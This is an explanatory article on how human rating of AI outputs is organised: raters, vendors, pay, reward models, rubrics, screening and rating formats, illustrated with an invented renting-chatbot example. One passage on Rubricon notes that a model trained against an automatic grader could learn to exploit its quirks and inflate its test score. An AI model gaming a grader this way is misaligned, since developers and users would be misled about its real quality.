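# How human evaluation of generative AI outputs is organised and designed

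## What human raters do and who takes part

Human evaluation of generative AI is the paid work of judging what AI models produce. *Raters* read chatbot answers, watch generated videos or listen to synthetic speech, then compare, score, check or correct them. AI developers use these judgments, or ratings, to train models, to choose between versions of a model, and to test software that grades outputs automatically. Many raters are contractors whom an outside firm recruits for the developer.

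### One rating from start to finish

The following example is invented, and later sections return to it. A company runs a chatbot that answers tenants' questions about renting, and it wants to know which of two versions, A and B, is better. It collects 400 questions from tenants and puts each one to both versions, which gives 400 pairs of responses. The company is the *client*, meaning that it orders the ratings and will use them.

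A tenant writes: "I'm moving out after three years and my landlord wants to keep my whole deposit to repaint. Can he?" Version A replies that the landlord can't, because repainting after three years is ordinary wear, and that he must return the money within 30 days. Version B replies that the rules depend on where the tenant lives, explains the difference between wear and damage, and suggests asking for a written list of deductions. Version A is shorter and more reassuring, but its 30-day deadline applies only in some places, and the tenant hasn't said where the flat is.

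The rater's screen shows the tenant's question and the two responses side by side, in random order and without the version names. This format is called a *pairwise comparison*. The rater judges which response is better and by how much, whether either contains a false or unsupported statement, and whether either misses what the tenant asked. To decide, the rater consults the *guidelines*, which are written instructions on what to judge and how to settle hard cases. Here the rater picks B, flags A's deadline, and types "gives a deadline without knowing the location" as the reason. A *reviewer* may then check the answer and accept it, correct it or send it back. The finished answer becomes one of 400 rows in a table, which the client counts.

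In the WIRED essay *I Work in Hollywood* (May 2026), the screenwriter Ruth Fowler describes a first contract reading conversations between users and a chatbot. She checked each one against a "bible" of how the chatbot should respond, scored it from 1 to 5 and typed a justification, which the managers wanted copied word for word from the scoring guidelines. The journalists in the Reuters Institute's *Meet the journalists training the AI models that might replace them* checked generated videos for visual errors, corrected transcripts of accented speech, and traced how a chatbot had arrived at facts it made up.

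### What the ratings are for

If the client wants to improve the chatbot as well as choose a version, the usual method is reinforcement learning. The model produces a response, the response gets a numerical score called the reward, and the training software adjusts the model to make high-reward responses more likely. This takes far more responses than people could read, so developers train a second model, called a *reward model*, on the human ratings. It takes a prompt and a response and outputs a score in the rater's place.

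The scores have no natural unit, and only the differences between them matter. For InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, treated the gap between two scores as a prediction about the rater. If the reward model gives A the score $r_A$ and B the score $r_B$, the predicted chance that a rater prefers B is

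$$P(\text{B preferred}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_B - r_A)}}$$

If responses A and B have equal scores, the predicted chance that a rater chooses B is 50%. A lead of 1.1 for B raises it to about 75%, and a lead of 3 to about 95%. Training adjusts the scores to make the raters' choices more probable. The reward model can then score responses that no rater has seen. InstructGPT's reward model predicted the choices of labellers outside its training group about 70% of the time, which is close to how often labellers agreed with one another (about 73%).

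Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, adds that when several people have rated the same output, somebody has to decide how to combine their answers before the reward model is trained on them. Some newer methods, such as direct preference optimisation, do not use a separate reward model but still train on the comparisons.

Rubrics are another way to turn human judgment into a reward. A *rubric* is a list of criteria for one prompt, each of which a response meets or fails. For the deposit question, a housing lawyer might require that the response mention location, distinguish wear from damage, and tell the tenant to ask for an itemised list. An *automatic grader*, an AI model that scores outputs in place of a person, checks each response against the list, and the share of criteria met can serve as the reward. People only need to prepare the rubric once per prompt, because the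 grader can apply it to every response the model gives. An experiment in *Autorubric* (2026) used 402 prompts with an average of 7.44 expert-curated criteria each, and the automatic grading for the whole training run cost about $12. The average score rose from 0.774 to 0.825 by the third pass through the data, then slipped back with further training. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) reports that checklist rewards clearly beat baselines that used a score on a fixed scale.

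The client's original question, whether A or B is better, can be answered by counting raters' preferences, without training a model on them. Ouyang and colleagues tested InstructGPT this way, on prompts from customers whose data was not used in training. Labellers preferred its responses to those of GPT-3, an older model of the same size, 85% of the time. They also preferred a version of InstructGPT with less than a hundredth as many parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to GPT-3.

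Human ratings are also used to check automatic graders. The client runs the grader on items that people have already rated and counts how often the two match. *Rubricon* (2026) tests AI-written rubrics in a similar way. Its experiment trained a small model on 1,204 health prompts with these rubrics, then used expert-written rubrics to score the model's responses to 500 other prompts. The same automatic grader applied the rubrics in training and in the final test, so a model that had learned to exploit the grader's quirks could have received an inflated test score. The *Autorubric* experiment guarded against this by having a different model regrade the responses.

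The same mistake matters more in some of these uses than in others. Suppose a rater picks A for the deposit question because it sounds more confident. When the client is choosing between versions, that changes one vote in 400. If careful ratings would have given B a win of 220 to 180, A would win only if raters made at least 21 such mistakes and none in the other direction. The client can also buy fresh ratings if the result looks odd.

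A single rating mistake has little effect on training because there are thousands of comparisons, but a habit that raters share affects what the model learns. If raters regularly favour confident answers, the reward model will score confidence highly on every topic, and the chatbot will give unsupported deadlines even to tenants whose questions were not among the 400. Fixing this requires collecting better ratings and training again.

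When a client checks an automated grader, it compares the grader's choices with human ratings and treats the ratings as correct. If a rater prefers the worse answer because it is written confidently, the check penalises a grader that chose the better answer and rewards one that made the same mistake as the rater. The client may then keep the worse grader and run it on a hundred thousand outputs that nobody will read. The ratings used to check graders therefore probably deserve the most care per item, even though there are usually far fewer of them than in a training set.

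### Who takes part

Between the client and the rater there is usually a *vendor*, a firm that recruits, manages and pays raters on the client's behalf. Within a project, a *lead* runs a team and answers questions about the guidelines. A typical division looks like this:

| | Sees | Decides | What the money is for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Client | The models, the purpose, the finished ratings | What to judge, how to combine answers, when to stop | Pays the vendor for ratings |
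| Vendor | The client's order; raters' identities, hours and quality scores | Whom to recruit, what to pay, whom to drop | Supplying ratings and the people who make them |
| Lead | The team's tasks and questions | How to read the guidelines in a doubtful case | Keeping a team accurate and on schedule |
| Reviewer | The task and the rater's finished answer | Whether to accept, correct or return it | Checking work |
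| Rater | The guidelines and one task at a time | The rating itself | Hours worked or tasks finished |

The client makes most of the choices that shape the data. Coyne lists among them who qualifies as a rater, how to word the instructions, how to check the answers and what to do with disagreement. It is often hard to tell who inside the client makes these choices. *Decoding Alignment* (Chalkidis, 2025) reviewed the public documents on six model families from five developers and found that they rarely made clear who had chosen the aims of training or which aim should take priority when two conflict.

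A vendor earns the difference between what clients pay and what raters receive. Mercor, a San Francisco vendor whose clients include OpenAI and Anthropic, took in $614 million in the first half of 2026, about 91% of it from developers of AI models. It pays roughly two thirds of its revenue to its contractors. These figures come from *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* (茄子, 2026), a Chinese summary of a report by the news site The Information on a financial document.

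In Fowler's account, a 22-year-old manager was in charge of about ten team leaders and data managers on the first project. On a later one, hundreds of people captioned videos while reviewers they never met scored them from 1 to 5 and sent back corrections as small as replacing "red" with "maroon". A colleague who had worked as a reviewer told Fowler that the promotion brought no extra pay. This is one person's word about one project, but it suggests that reviewers can gain authority without earning more.

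Raters often don't know who the client is. Vendors tend to use code names for projects, and confidentiality agreements forbid raters to discuss the details. Leads may know little more. Fowler's first project, for example, was meant to last two months at 20 hours a week, but it stopped after two weeks, and the manager wrote to the team, "I had no idea this was coming." A rater choosing between two responses may therefore not know whether the choice will be used to train a model, decide a release or test a grader, although how much harm a careless choice does depends on its use.

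Some raters have fewer intermediaries between them and the AI company. One journalist in the Reuters Institute's article worked for six months at xAI itself, correcting the output of its chatbot Grok, and another took a job as a data labelling analyst for Meta.

### From InstructGPT to professionals who write rubrics

Researchers first used human feedback of this kind to train simulated robots and players of Atari games, and then models that summarise text. InstructGPT extended the method to nearly any user request, and its arrangements became an early pattern for the industry. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through the vendor Scale AI and the freelance marketplace Upwork, after a screening test. The contractors wrote example answers, which went into a training set of about 13,000 prompts. They also ranked responses to about 33,000 prompts, and OpenAI used the rankings to train the reward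 model. A labeller ranked between four and nine responses at a time, and a ranking of nine yields 36 pairwise comparisons, so a small team could produce a lot of data. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that the resulting model follows the preferences of a specific group, mostly the labellers and the researchers, and not "human values" in general.

A capable generalist can tell whether a chatbot followed an instruction or was rude, but will struggle to tell whether a contract clause is enforceable or a diagnosis plausible. Software can test code by running it, but most professional work has no such test, and in 2025 and 2026 developers increasingly paid professionals to supply one. Axios' *New gig alert* (November 2025) described Mercor paying doctors and lawyers to train AI, and relayed reports that OpenAI was working with music students from Juilliard and former investment bankers. These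 specialists still judge outputs, but many also write rubrics and model answers, and try to find requests that current models fail. Ordinary scoring also continued, as in Fowler's 1-to-5 task from the autumn of 2025.

Public documentation has not kept up with this change. Chalkidis found that developers describe the format of their preference ratings fairly openly but give few details on how they select and train raters. Chalkidis also found that developers disclose less about human feedback in recent releases than in earlier ones. As a result, a 2022 paper is still one of the fuller descriptions of such a project from the client's side, and much of the evidence on current practice comes from raters and the journalists who interview them.

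### How large the workforce is

The clearest recent figures are for Mercor alone. In November 2025 it was paying out more than $1.5 million a day and advertising contract work at $20 to $185 an hour, according to Slashdot's *A New White-Collar Gig Economy*, which summarises a Bloomberg story. By August 2026 it was paying more than $4 million a day to 30,000 contractors, according to *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026), a New York Times article reprinted in The Star. The later figure is plausible because 茄子 puts Mercor's June revenue at an annual rate of $2 billion, and two thirds of that is about $3.7 million a day. Demand was still growing at the end of November 2026, when The Information's *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows* reported plans for an Asian office that would seek Chinese developers as clients.

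Four million dollars a day divided among 30,000 contractors is about $133 each. According to Fowler, Mercor says its average rate is $105 an hour. If both figures are right, the average contractor gets about an hour and a quarter of paid work a day, which is consistent with raters' descriptions of work that stops and starts.

Headline rates are a poor guide to what raters generally earn. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) mentions $150 an hour and more for specialists. The Communications Workers of America's *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine* reports a survey of 160 data workers in the United States, some of whom rate search results rather than chatbots. The median respondent earned $15 an hour for 29 paid hours a week, or about $22,600 a year. A union and an advocacy group ran the survey, and 160 people cannot represent the whole workforce, but sampling alone cannot explain so large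 a gap in hourly rates. Two thirds of respondents spent at least three further hours a week at their computers waiting for tasks, and only 30% of respondents said they received pay for time without tasks.

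## Deciding what a rating stands for and choosing the raters

Suppose a rater picks B for the deposit question, but the client's product manager would have picked A from the same two responses. Whether the rater has made a mistake depends on why the client wanted the rating. The client may want its own judgment applied to more cases than its staff can read, information it doesn't have, or a decision from the members of the public whom the chatbot will affect. Coyne calls these the extension, evidence and authority models of annotation. The choice of model also affects whom the client should recruit and what to do when raters disagree.

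### Three roles for a rater

On the extension model, raters answer as the project's designers would if the designers had time. Good recruits predict the designers' choices well. If the product manager would have picked A, a rater who picks B has made an error, and the designers can overrule that rating without further argument. When three raters split two to one, the dissenting rater has probably misread what the designers want, so the client loses little by taking the majority answer.

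Designers who want to know whether the 30-day deadline is correct are in a different position, because they may be wrong about it themselves. On the evidence model, a rating gives them a reason to change their minds. The raters need to know the subject, and an error is a false belief about the law, even one that the designers share. Majority voting can still help, for a reason that the Marquis de Condorcet worked out in the eighteenth century. If three raters judge independently and each is right with probability $p$, the majority is right with probability

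$$p^3 + 3p^2(1-p)$$

If three lawyers are each right 80% of the time, their majority vote is right about 90% of the time. If three generalists are each right only 40% of the time because they tend to fall for confident wrong answers, their majority vote is right about 35% of the time. Adding more such generalists makes the result less accurate, even though a larger vote looks more convincing.

Sometimes a rating stands for what a community thinks, such as whether tenants find a reply patronising. The client then needs something like a poll, with raters who resemble the community or know it well. Tenants can't be mistaken about whether they feel patronised, so the main danger is an unrepresentative sample. If 30% of tenants feel patronised, the client should record 30%, because a majority vote would reduce the result to "not patronising" and hide the minority's response.

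On the authority model, raters have the authority to decide how the chatbot should behave because of who they are. Coyne compares them to a "mini-legislature". A single contractor lacks this authority, but a group chosen at random to represent the public might have it, provided the developer agrees to be bound by its answers. A rater's answer can't be wrong by any outside standard, as long as it is a reasonable view of the question. When raters disagree, how to combine their votes is a question of fairness. Majority rule is the usual default, though a minority group may have a claim to extra weight.

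One objection to the authority model is that the designers write the questions, pay the raters and can dismiss them. Coyne replies that governments also set up independent agencies, some of which supervise the government itself. The comparison works only if the developer actually leaves the raters independent, and a contractor whom the vendor can drop for unusual answers is not much like an independent regulator.

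Projects seldom say which model they follow, but it can be inferred from their methods. Coyne classes InstructGPT under the extension model. OpenAI's researchers wrote that they were aligning the system to their own preferences. They answered raters' questions about hard cases in a shared chat room and chose raters using a soft cutoff of 75% agreement with the researchers. Anthropic's 2022 work on a helpful and harmless assistant comes closer to the evidence model. Its researchers mostly let raters interpret "helpful" and "harmless" as they saw fit and did not filter them by agreement. They hoped that varied opinions would be as valuable as a smaller, more carefully checked dataset.

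Both projects also did things that fit a different model. OpenAI asked applicants how well they could recognise speech that is sensitive for different groups, which treats them as having knowledge of their own. Anthropic's researchers discussed hard cases with raters on Slack, which let the researchers' own views influence the ratings. Coyne considers these minor inconsistencies. Recruiting a cross-section of the public and then removing the people who disagree with the designers would be a serious one, since their disagreement was the reason for recruiting them. A developer that did this could also tell the public that representative people had made the decision, even though the developer had kept control throughout.

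Raters can be confused about this too. OpenAI instructed them to make sure that outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless", without saying by whose standard, so one rater might apply company policy while another followed their own conscience. Coyne suggests that this partly explains why raters so often disagree, which is plausible but untested. Part of the remedy is for guidelines to state whether raters should give their personal opinion.

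### Legal accuracy and tone in the tenant example

The client needs evidence from somebody who knows housing law on whether version A's deadline is correct, because that is a question of fact. The choice between a warm and a neutral tone for the chatbot has no correct answer in the same sense. Coyne argues that the company may decide matters of style itself, since it owns the product and its reputation is at stake. Trained generalists can judge the 400 pairs by the company's style, and they make an error when they depart from it.

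The distinction is less clear if the company's policy is to use whatever tone tenants like best. The raters are then extending the designers' wishes by finding out what other people prefer, and the client should recruit tenants as raters. Coyne allows this mixture because the two aims don't conflict.

If raters are asked only "Which response is better?", one may choose A for its warmth and another may choose B for its accuracy, and the client can't tell from the votes which quality decided the result. Coyne's main recommendation is to separate the qualities and give each its own raters, instructions and checks. Here, housing lawyers would mark false or unsupported statements, and generalists would compare tone without judging legal accuracy.

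That costs more, and somebody still has to decide how much accuracy should count against tone. Coyne doesn't say what the weighting should be, but points out that a single overall score already contains one, even if nobody chose it. The client might decide that a response with a serious legal error loses regardless of its tone, and have the lawyers and generalists apply that rule.

Some tenants may ask a renting chatbot whether their city should cap rents. Coyne would have a representative group decide whether a chatbot should take sides on such political questions. For one company's renting chatbot, such a group would probably cost more than the question is worth, so the client will decide alone. Coyne's argument is stronger for a general chatbot with hundreds of millions of users.

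### Where raters come from

Clients can use generalists, crowdworkers (people who pick up short tasks on open marketplaces such as Amazon Mechanical Turk), specialists, their own staff, or the product's users. AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card* compares the median hourly rates that platforms advertised up to 4 December 2026. Crowdwork has often paid less. For *A Needle in a Haystack*, Zhang, Mille and colleagues (2023) paid Mechanical Turk workers about $7.50 an hour for a trial task.

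| Raters | Can usually judge | Often can't judge | Hourly pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generalists | Whether a response follows instructions, reads clearly and has the right tone | Specialised facts | $12 to $160 for English-language roles |
| Screened crowdworkers | Short tasks with clear criteria | Specialised facts, or cases that need knowledge of the client | About $7.50 in the 2023 trial |
| Domain experts | Facts and professional practice in their own field | Other fields, or how a beginner will read the answer | Law $20 to $141; medicine and nursing $37 to $180 |
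| In-house staff | What the company wants | How outsiders react | Salary |
| Users | Whether the response helped them | Whether it is true | Usually nothing |

The ranges run from the lowest platform median to the highest, so individual adverts can fall outside them. The English-language range includes specialist roles as well as general ones, which probably explains its upper end.

Expertise alone doesn't explain the gaps in pay. For law, medicine and finance roles open to US residents, Surge AI advertised a median of $300 an hour and Volga Partners $24. For the typical kind of work open to US residents, the best-paying platform offered 4.35 times as much as the worst-paying one. If a lawyer needed ten minutes for each of the 400 pairs, rating them all once would take about 67 hours. The lawyer would earn about $1,300 at the lowest median rate for law or $9,400 at the highest, and the vendor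 would add its margin to that.

An expert is no better qualified than a generalist outside a fairly narrow field. A lawyer who knows the deposit rules in one country may not know the deposit deadline in another, so a client that hires lawyers for all 400 questions may be paying for expertise that covers only some of them.

Vendors often use both generalist and specialist raters. According to a Guardian report quoted in casilli.fr's *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I’m Even Mentioned in It)* (2025), GlobalLogic, a main contractor for Google's AI raters, divides them into generalist raters and "super raters", who include small groups of specialists. Most of its first hires for these roles were teachers, and others were writers or had master's degrees. Teachers are well placed to notice a muddled explanation, but their teaching background is no particular reason to trust their judgment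 on a specialist subject such as cardiology.

Smaller companies may not need a vendor. *How many people should annotate my LLM outputs?* (hamel.dev, 2025) advises most small and medium-sized firms to appoint one domain expert, such as a psychologist for a mental health chatbot, as a "benevolent dictator" who sets the quality standard and settles arguments about it. This suits a narrow product whose owners trust the expert's judgment. But with only one rater, there are no disagreements that might expose the expert's mistakes. According to the same article, organisations working across several domains or cultures may need more people, which probably includes a company whose renting chatbot covers many legal systems.

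Users are unpaid and numerous, and they know what they wanted. Developers have used their votes for training. According to Chalkidis, Anthropic's 2022 project first trained its reward models on comparisons from Stack Exchange, Reddit and Wikipedia, treating upvotes as preferences, and then on its own raters' choices. Users are least reliable when judging facts, because people tend to ask about things they don't know. For example, the tenant who wants the deposit back would probably be very pleased with version A.

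### How clients and vendors screen raters

Screening usually begins with credentials. An applicant submits a CV and perhaps a degree certificate or professional licence, and the vendor checks that the applicant's field matches the work. The nearest equivalent on open marketplaces is a work record. Zhang and colleagues admitted only workers in the United States who had completed more than 1,000 tasks, with at least 99% of their work approved.

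Some vendors, including Mercor, also have an AI system interview applicants about their experience and field, and use the results to help choose recruits. This lets a vendor interview far more people than its staff could. An interview can reveal that an applicant who claims to be a housing lawyer doesn't know what a deposit scheme is, but someone who talks well about the law may still rate carelessly.

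A qualification test is closer to the job itself, because applicants rate sample outputs and the organisers compare those ratings with answers they already have. For Llama 2, Meta tested applicants' grammar, reading comprehension and writing style, asked them questions on sensitive topics, and had them grade responses and write their own. Chalkidis notes that Meta described these tests for the people who wrote example answers, and that it is unclear whether the people who compared responses also took them.

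Whoever writes the answer key decides what the test selects for. If the product manager writes it, the applicants who pass will be those who agree with the product manager. That suits the tone ratings, but on legal questions it could exclude an applicant who is right to disagree. If the aim is to collect representative opinion, the test should check that people have read the question but hardly screen them by their opinions.

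The last step is a longer trial, because some people do careful work on three examples but rush or give up when there are forty. The trial can also give the organisers enough ratings to tell a worker's judgments from random clicking.

### High agreement and correct answers

Zhang and colleagues published unusually complete figures for such a process. The figures are for Mechanical Turk in 2023, before AI tools were as widespread as they are now. The job was to evaluate short summaries of documents. In the qualification task, workers studied six criteria, such as whether the summary was faithful to the document, and restated the instructions in their own words. They then rated three summaries, and the researchers compared these ratings with their own. The last document contained a highlighted instruction to ignore the task and select particular answers, which identified workers who were not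 reading.

| Stage | Workers remaining |
|---|---|
| Began the qualification task | 200 |
| Followed the hidden instruction | 138 |
| Made no more than one mistake | 26 (13%) |
| Began the longer trial | 19 |
| Finished it | 12 (6%) |

The longer trial took about an hour and involved 40 ratings. It had no pass mark, so the final drop from 19 workers to 12 was entirely due to people stopping, for whatever reason. One of the 12 gave scores faster than a person could normally read the documents, and the researchers noticed only because that worker's scores disagreed with everyone else's. The whole process cost $514, or about $43 for each of the 12 workers. Most applicants earned only the $1 fee for the qualification task, which Zhang and colleagues equate to $2 an hour.

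The researchers then gave the 12 a new task, which eight of them finished. They measured agreement on a scale where 1 means complete agreement and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. Agreement was 0.534 among the screened workers, compared with 0.080 among 276 unscreened workers. For a client that wants consistent ratings, $43 per worker was good value.

Zhang and colleagues also tested whether the consistent ratings were correct by comparing the workers' scores on 50 questions from the task with those of a group of experts. The correlation was 0.03, where 1 means the two groups ranked the summaries identically and 0 means their rankings were unrelated. The margin of error ran from −0.61 to 0.65, so the workers may have agreed with the experts fairly well or hardly at all. The researchers concluded that their screening did not guarantee correct answers, and suggested adding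 a check for correctness to the longer trial. OpenAI's GPT-4 matched the experts much better, with a correlation of 0.83.

The experts were also an imperfect standard. In the longer trial, which asked how well each summary captured the important points, three researchers in the field agreed with one another less than the best-matched screened workers did. Importance is partly a matter of opinion, and people who know a subject may have more developed opinions to disagree over. Screening for agreement can therefore select people who share a simple way of reading the task. On the extension model, that may be good enough if the designers read the task the same way. For the tenants' legal questions, agreement is a poor guide, because five generalists can all find version A's deadline convincing even if it is wrong.

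### When the task doesn't fit the rater

Even well-screened raters will get prompts on unfamiliar subjects, so the project needs a rule for handling them. Until December 2024, Google's guidelines told GlobalLogic's raters to skip a prompt if they lacked "critical expertise (e.g. coding, math)" to rate it. Techzine's *Google's Gemini terms force contractors to review AI responses* gives the example of a rater with no scientific background, who could skip a niche question about cardiology.

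Google then reversed the rule for raters working on its Gemini models. Engadget's *Google accused of using novices to fact-check Gemini's AI answers* reports that, under new internal guidance seen by TechCrunch, raters "should not skip prompts that require specialized domain knowledge". They were to rate the parts they understood and add a note that they lacked the knowledge for the rest. They could still skip a prompt if much of the information was missing, or if it contained harmful content that required special consent forms.

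The worry was that Gemini would become less accurate on subjects such as health, where a confident error could hurt someone. One contractor objected that skipping was meant "to increase accuracy by giving it to someone better". In Android Authority's *Google accused of lowering the bar for how reviewers rate Gemini output* (2024), Google spokesperson Shira McNamara replied that raters also give useful feedback on style and format, and that their ratings "do not directly impact our algorithms" but help, in aggregate, to measure how well systems work. Google also told Engadget that accuracy need not suffer, since it was asking people to rate only what they understood.

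Google's defence is reasonable if the form has separate ratings for each part of the response. Somebody who knows no cardiology can still report that a response is badly formatted, and the client can exclude that person's rating of the medical content. The defence fails if the form also requires one overall score, because that score combines the rater's guess about the medicine with their judgement of the formatting, and a note in a comment box doesn't remove the guess. The point about algorithms is weaker, because a developer that measures its systems with these ratings may use the results to decide what to release or fix, so a mistaken rating can affect the product even if it never enters a training set.

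### What developers disclose about their raters

Outsiders can seldom tell which raters judged what. Chalkidis graded developers' documents on ten questions, including how the developer hired, selected and prepared its raters. Only the early documents for OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude and Meta's Llama contained much substantive information.

In 2022 OpenAI reported that three quarters of its InstructGPT raters were under 35 and about 90% had a degree. Just over half were Southeast Asian, and 17% were American. Anthropic's raters in the same year were all in the United States, 68% were white, and more than 70% had a degree. Meta described the tests it used to select raters for Llama 2, but not how many people passed or who they were. Google wrote that it considered diversity of gender, age and ethnicity for "certain data creation and evaluation initiatives", but did not make clear whether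 these included preference ratings for Gemini. Chalkidis found nothing about how raters were hired in the documents for Google's Gemma or Alibaba's Qwen.

Chalkidis suggests that later documents contain so little about human feedback because developers now write mainly about new capabilities, their feedback methods may have changed too little to seem worth describing, and AI-generated feedback has replaced some human feedback. Commercial secrecy may also play a part. The lack of detail can leave readers unable to tell whether doctors or generalists approved a chatbot's medical answers.

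A more recent example is Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, from September 2026. A system card is a developer's description of a new model and its safety tests. This one has more than 200 pages, and its section on crowd workers is a single paragraph. Workers hired through "data work platforms" choose between outputs, evaluate safety and try to provoke bad behaviour. Anthropic promises to use only platforms that share its belief in fair pay and are committed to safe working practices, and says its procurement contracts set standards for workers' wellbeing. The paragraph does not give the number of workers, their countries or qualifications, or how they were screened.

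## Choosing what is judged and in what form

After finding suitable raters, a client has to decide what they will record. For the deposit question, a rater could score each response, say which is better, check both against a list of criteria, or highlight the mistakes. If the client picks the wrong form, it can't recover the missing information from the finished ratings.

### One pair of responses in four forms

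Version A gives the tenant a 30-day deadline even though the location is unknown, while version B explains that the rules vary. A careful rater might record the following.

| Form | Version A | Version B | What the client doesn't learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score from 1 to 5 | 2 | 4 | Why A scored lower |
| Pairwise comparison | Loses | Wins | Whether either response is good |
| Rubric with four criteria | Meets 1 | Meets 3 | Anything the list leaves out |
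| Error marking | "within 30 days": unsupported, serious | No marks | What a response omits or does well |

The client can see from the scores that A is poor as well as worse than B. The client can also average the scores over the 400 questions and compare the averages with those of a later version. But the scores don't show whether A lost points for the deadline or for its tone, and one rater may give a 4 where another would give a 3.

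The choice of scale slightly affects how reliable the scores are. In *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had 12 graduate students rate the same 150 items from 0 to 5, from 0 to 10 and from 0 to 100, with fractions allowed. The reliability of the students' average score, where 1 is perfect, was 0.957 on the 0 to 5 scale, 0.941 on the 0 to 10 scale and 0.953 on the 0 to 100 scale. But averaging over 12 people removes most individual quirks, and the same figures imply a reliability of only about 0.65, 0.57 and 0.63 for one student, so a client that buys a single score per response gets much noisier data.

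Scores also depend on whether the rater sees one response or two. *Peering Through Preferences* (2023) compared the scores from 1 to 7 that annotators gave to single responses with the scores they gave to responses shown in pairs. The two sets of scores produced inconsistent rankings in 58% of 500 comparisons. The paper attributes this to annotators attending to different qualities in the two settings.

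In a pairwise comparison, raters choose the better of two responses, so they don't have to agree on what a score of 4 means. But their choice doesn't show how much better that response is. It gets the same win whether the other has one clumsy sentence or tells a tenant to stop paying rent.

The client's rubric takes the housing lawyer's three criteria (location, wear versus damage, and the itemised list) and adds a fourth, that the response answers the yes-or-no question directly. A meets only the fourth criterion and B meets the other three. None of the four covers deadlines, so A loses no points directly for its most serious mistake. A better rubric would also deduct points for unsupported legal claims.

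In error marking, the rater highlights each error, such as a wrong deadline in a chatbot's legal advice, then chooses a category and rates how serious it is. This gives engineers specific errors to fix. The method works badly for omissions because raters can't highlight missing text, such as advice about an itemised list. A chatbot that answered every question with "Please consult a lawyer" would receive very few error marks, even though its answers would be unhelpful.

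### Turning answers into a ranking

The simplest rubric total is the share of criteria met, which gives A 25% and B 75%. A client that cares more about some criteria can give each one a weight $w_j$, and set $s_j$ to 1 if the response meets the criterion and 0 if it doesn't:

$$\text{score} = \frac{\sum_j w_j s_j}{\sum_j w_j}$$

Suppose location has a weight of 5, the wear distinction 3, the itemised list 2 and the direct answer 2. A then scores 2/12, or 17%, and B scores 10/12, or 83%. Weights can also reverse a ranking. A response that only mentioned location would score 42%, while one that gave a direct answer and suggested the list would score 33%, despite meeting twice as many criteria.

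In *MKA*, Singh, Yogin and colleagues (2026) use this formula for a Google DeepMind benchmark of professional tasks, with weights from 1 to 5. They average the totals over tasks and don't report how often a model meets every criterion. With an average of 71 criteria per task, a model that met each one 99% of the time, independently, would meet all of them on only about half the tasks.

Comparisons need a different calculation. The usual choice is the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each version a strength. If A has strength $a$ and B has strength $b$, then

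$$P(\text{A beats B}) = \frac{e^a}{e^a + e^b}$$

This is the reward model's formula rearranged, with one number for each version of the chatbot instead of one for each response. Suppose B wins on 220 of the 400 questions and A on 180. The odds in B's favour are 220/180, or about 1.22, and the gap $b-a$ is the natural logarithm of the odds, about 0.20. Only the gap matters, so the client can set $a$ to 0 and $b$ to 0.20. The model then gives B a 55% chance of winning, which matches its share of the wins.

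The model is more useful when there are more versions. Suppose the client builds version C and raters prefer it to B 60% of the time. The odds are 1.5, which puts C about 0.41 above B and 0.61 above A. The predicted chance that C beats A is

$$\frac{e^{0.61}}{e^{0.61} + e^{0}} \approx 65\%$$

although nobody has compared C with A. Ten versions make 45 possible pairings, so this can save a lot of work. The results rarely fit perfectly, and software therefore looks for the strengths that make them most probable. If $n_{ij}$ is the number of times version $i$ beat version $j$, and $s_i$ is the strength of version $i$, it maximises

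$$\sum_{i,j} n_{ij} \ln \frac{e^{s_i}}{e^{s_i}+e^{s_j}}$$

A single strength per version can't represent circular preferences. Raters might prefer B to A for its accuracy, C to B for its brevity, and A to C for its warmth. If all three pairs were compared equally often and the winning margins were the same, the model would give all three versions the same strength and predict that each has a 50% chance of winning any comparison.

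### Ties

The basic Bradley–Terry model doesn't allow for ties, but raters often find two responses equally good. Suppose they prefer B on 170 questions, prefer A on 130 and call 100 a tie. Counting each tie as half a win for both versions gives the 220 to 180 result above. Leaving the ties out gives B 57% of the remaining questions and widens the strength gap from 0.20 to 0.27. Reporting only that B "wins or ties" 67.5% of the time can make the result sound more decisive than it is, because A wins or ties 57.5% of the time.

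Raters seem to use ties sensibly when the client allows them. In *Same Words, Different Judgments* (2026), 106 people in the United States judged responses as text or as audio, choosing a winner or a tie and rating each response on a 100-point scale. Text raters' scores for the two responses differed by an average of 41.7 points when they chose a winner and 3.3 when they called a tie. For audio, the figures were 27.9 and 3.9. A forced choice would have recorded the near-equal pairs in the same way as the clear wins. Asking raters how much better the winner is, as the tenant project does, records even more about the difference between responses.

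### Order effects

The same raters scored the response they saw second slightly higher, by an estimated 2.6 points. AI judges often favour the first response instead. *PRIMEAPE* (2026) gave AI judges each pair in both orders. In 15.0% of comparisons, the judges both times chose whichever response came first, and in 4.2% whichever came second. *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026) ran a similar test on four AI judges, using 1,200 pairs for each. When the judges had to pick a winner, swapping the order reversed the verdict on 24% to 53% of pairs.

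Clients usually deal with this by randomising the order. Suppose raters choose the second response regardless of its content in 30% of comparisons, and favour B by 60 to 40 in the other 70%. If B always came second, it would win 72% of the comparisons. If it always came first, it would win 42%, and the client would choose the wrong version. In random order, B wins 57%, so the client chooses the right version, though its lead is smaller than in the attentive choices alone. The client can measure the effect by showing some pairs to two raters in opposite orders and counting how often both choose the same position.

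### Length and confident style

Length is harder to deal with, because longer responses often contain more useful material. In *Same Words, Different Judgments*, longer responses got higher ratings, and the effect was stronger for text than for audio. The longer responses may have been better, so their higher ratings don't establish a bias.

*Judging the Judges* (2026) uses two tests to examine whether AI judges prefer longer responses for their length or their quality. One compares a response with a padded version of itself, and the other compares a complete response with a truncated one. A judge that favours only length will choose the longer response in both tests, while one that responds to quality should reject the padding. Three judges leaned towards the padded responses and Claude leaned slightly against them, but all four chose the complete response at least 88% of the time. Most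 of these judges therefore favoured length but also had some ability to recognise quality. A client could run the padding test on human judges by padding a few dozen of the tenant responses.

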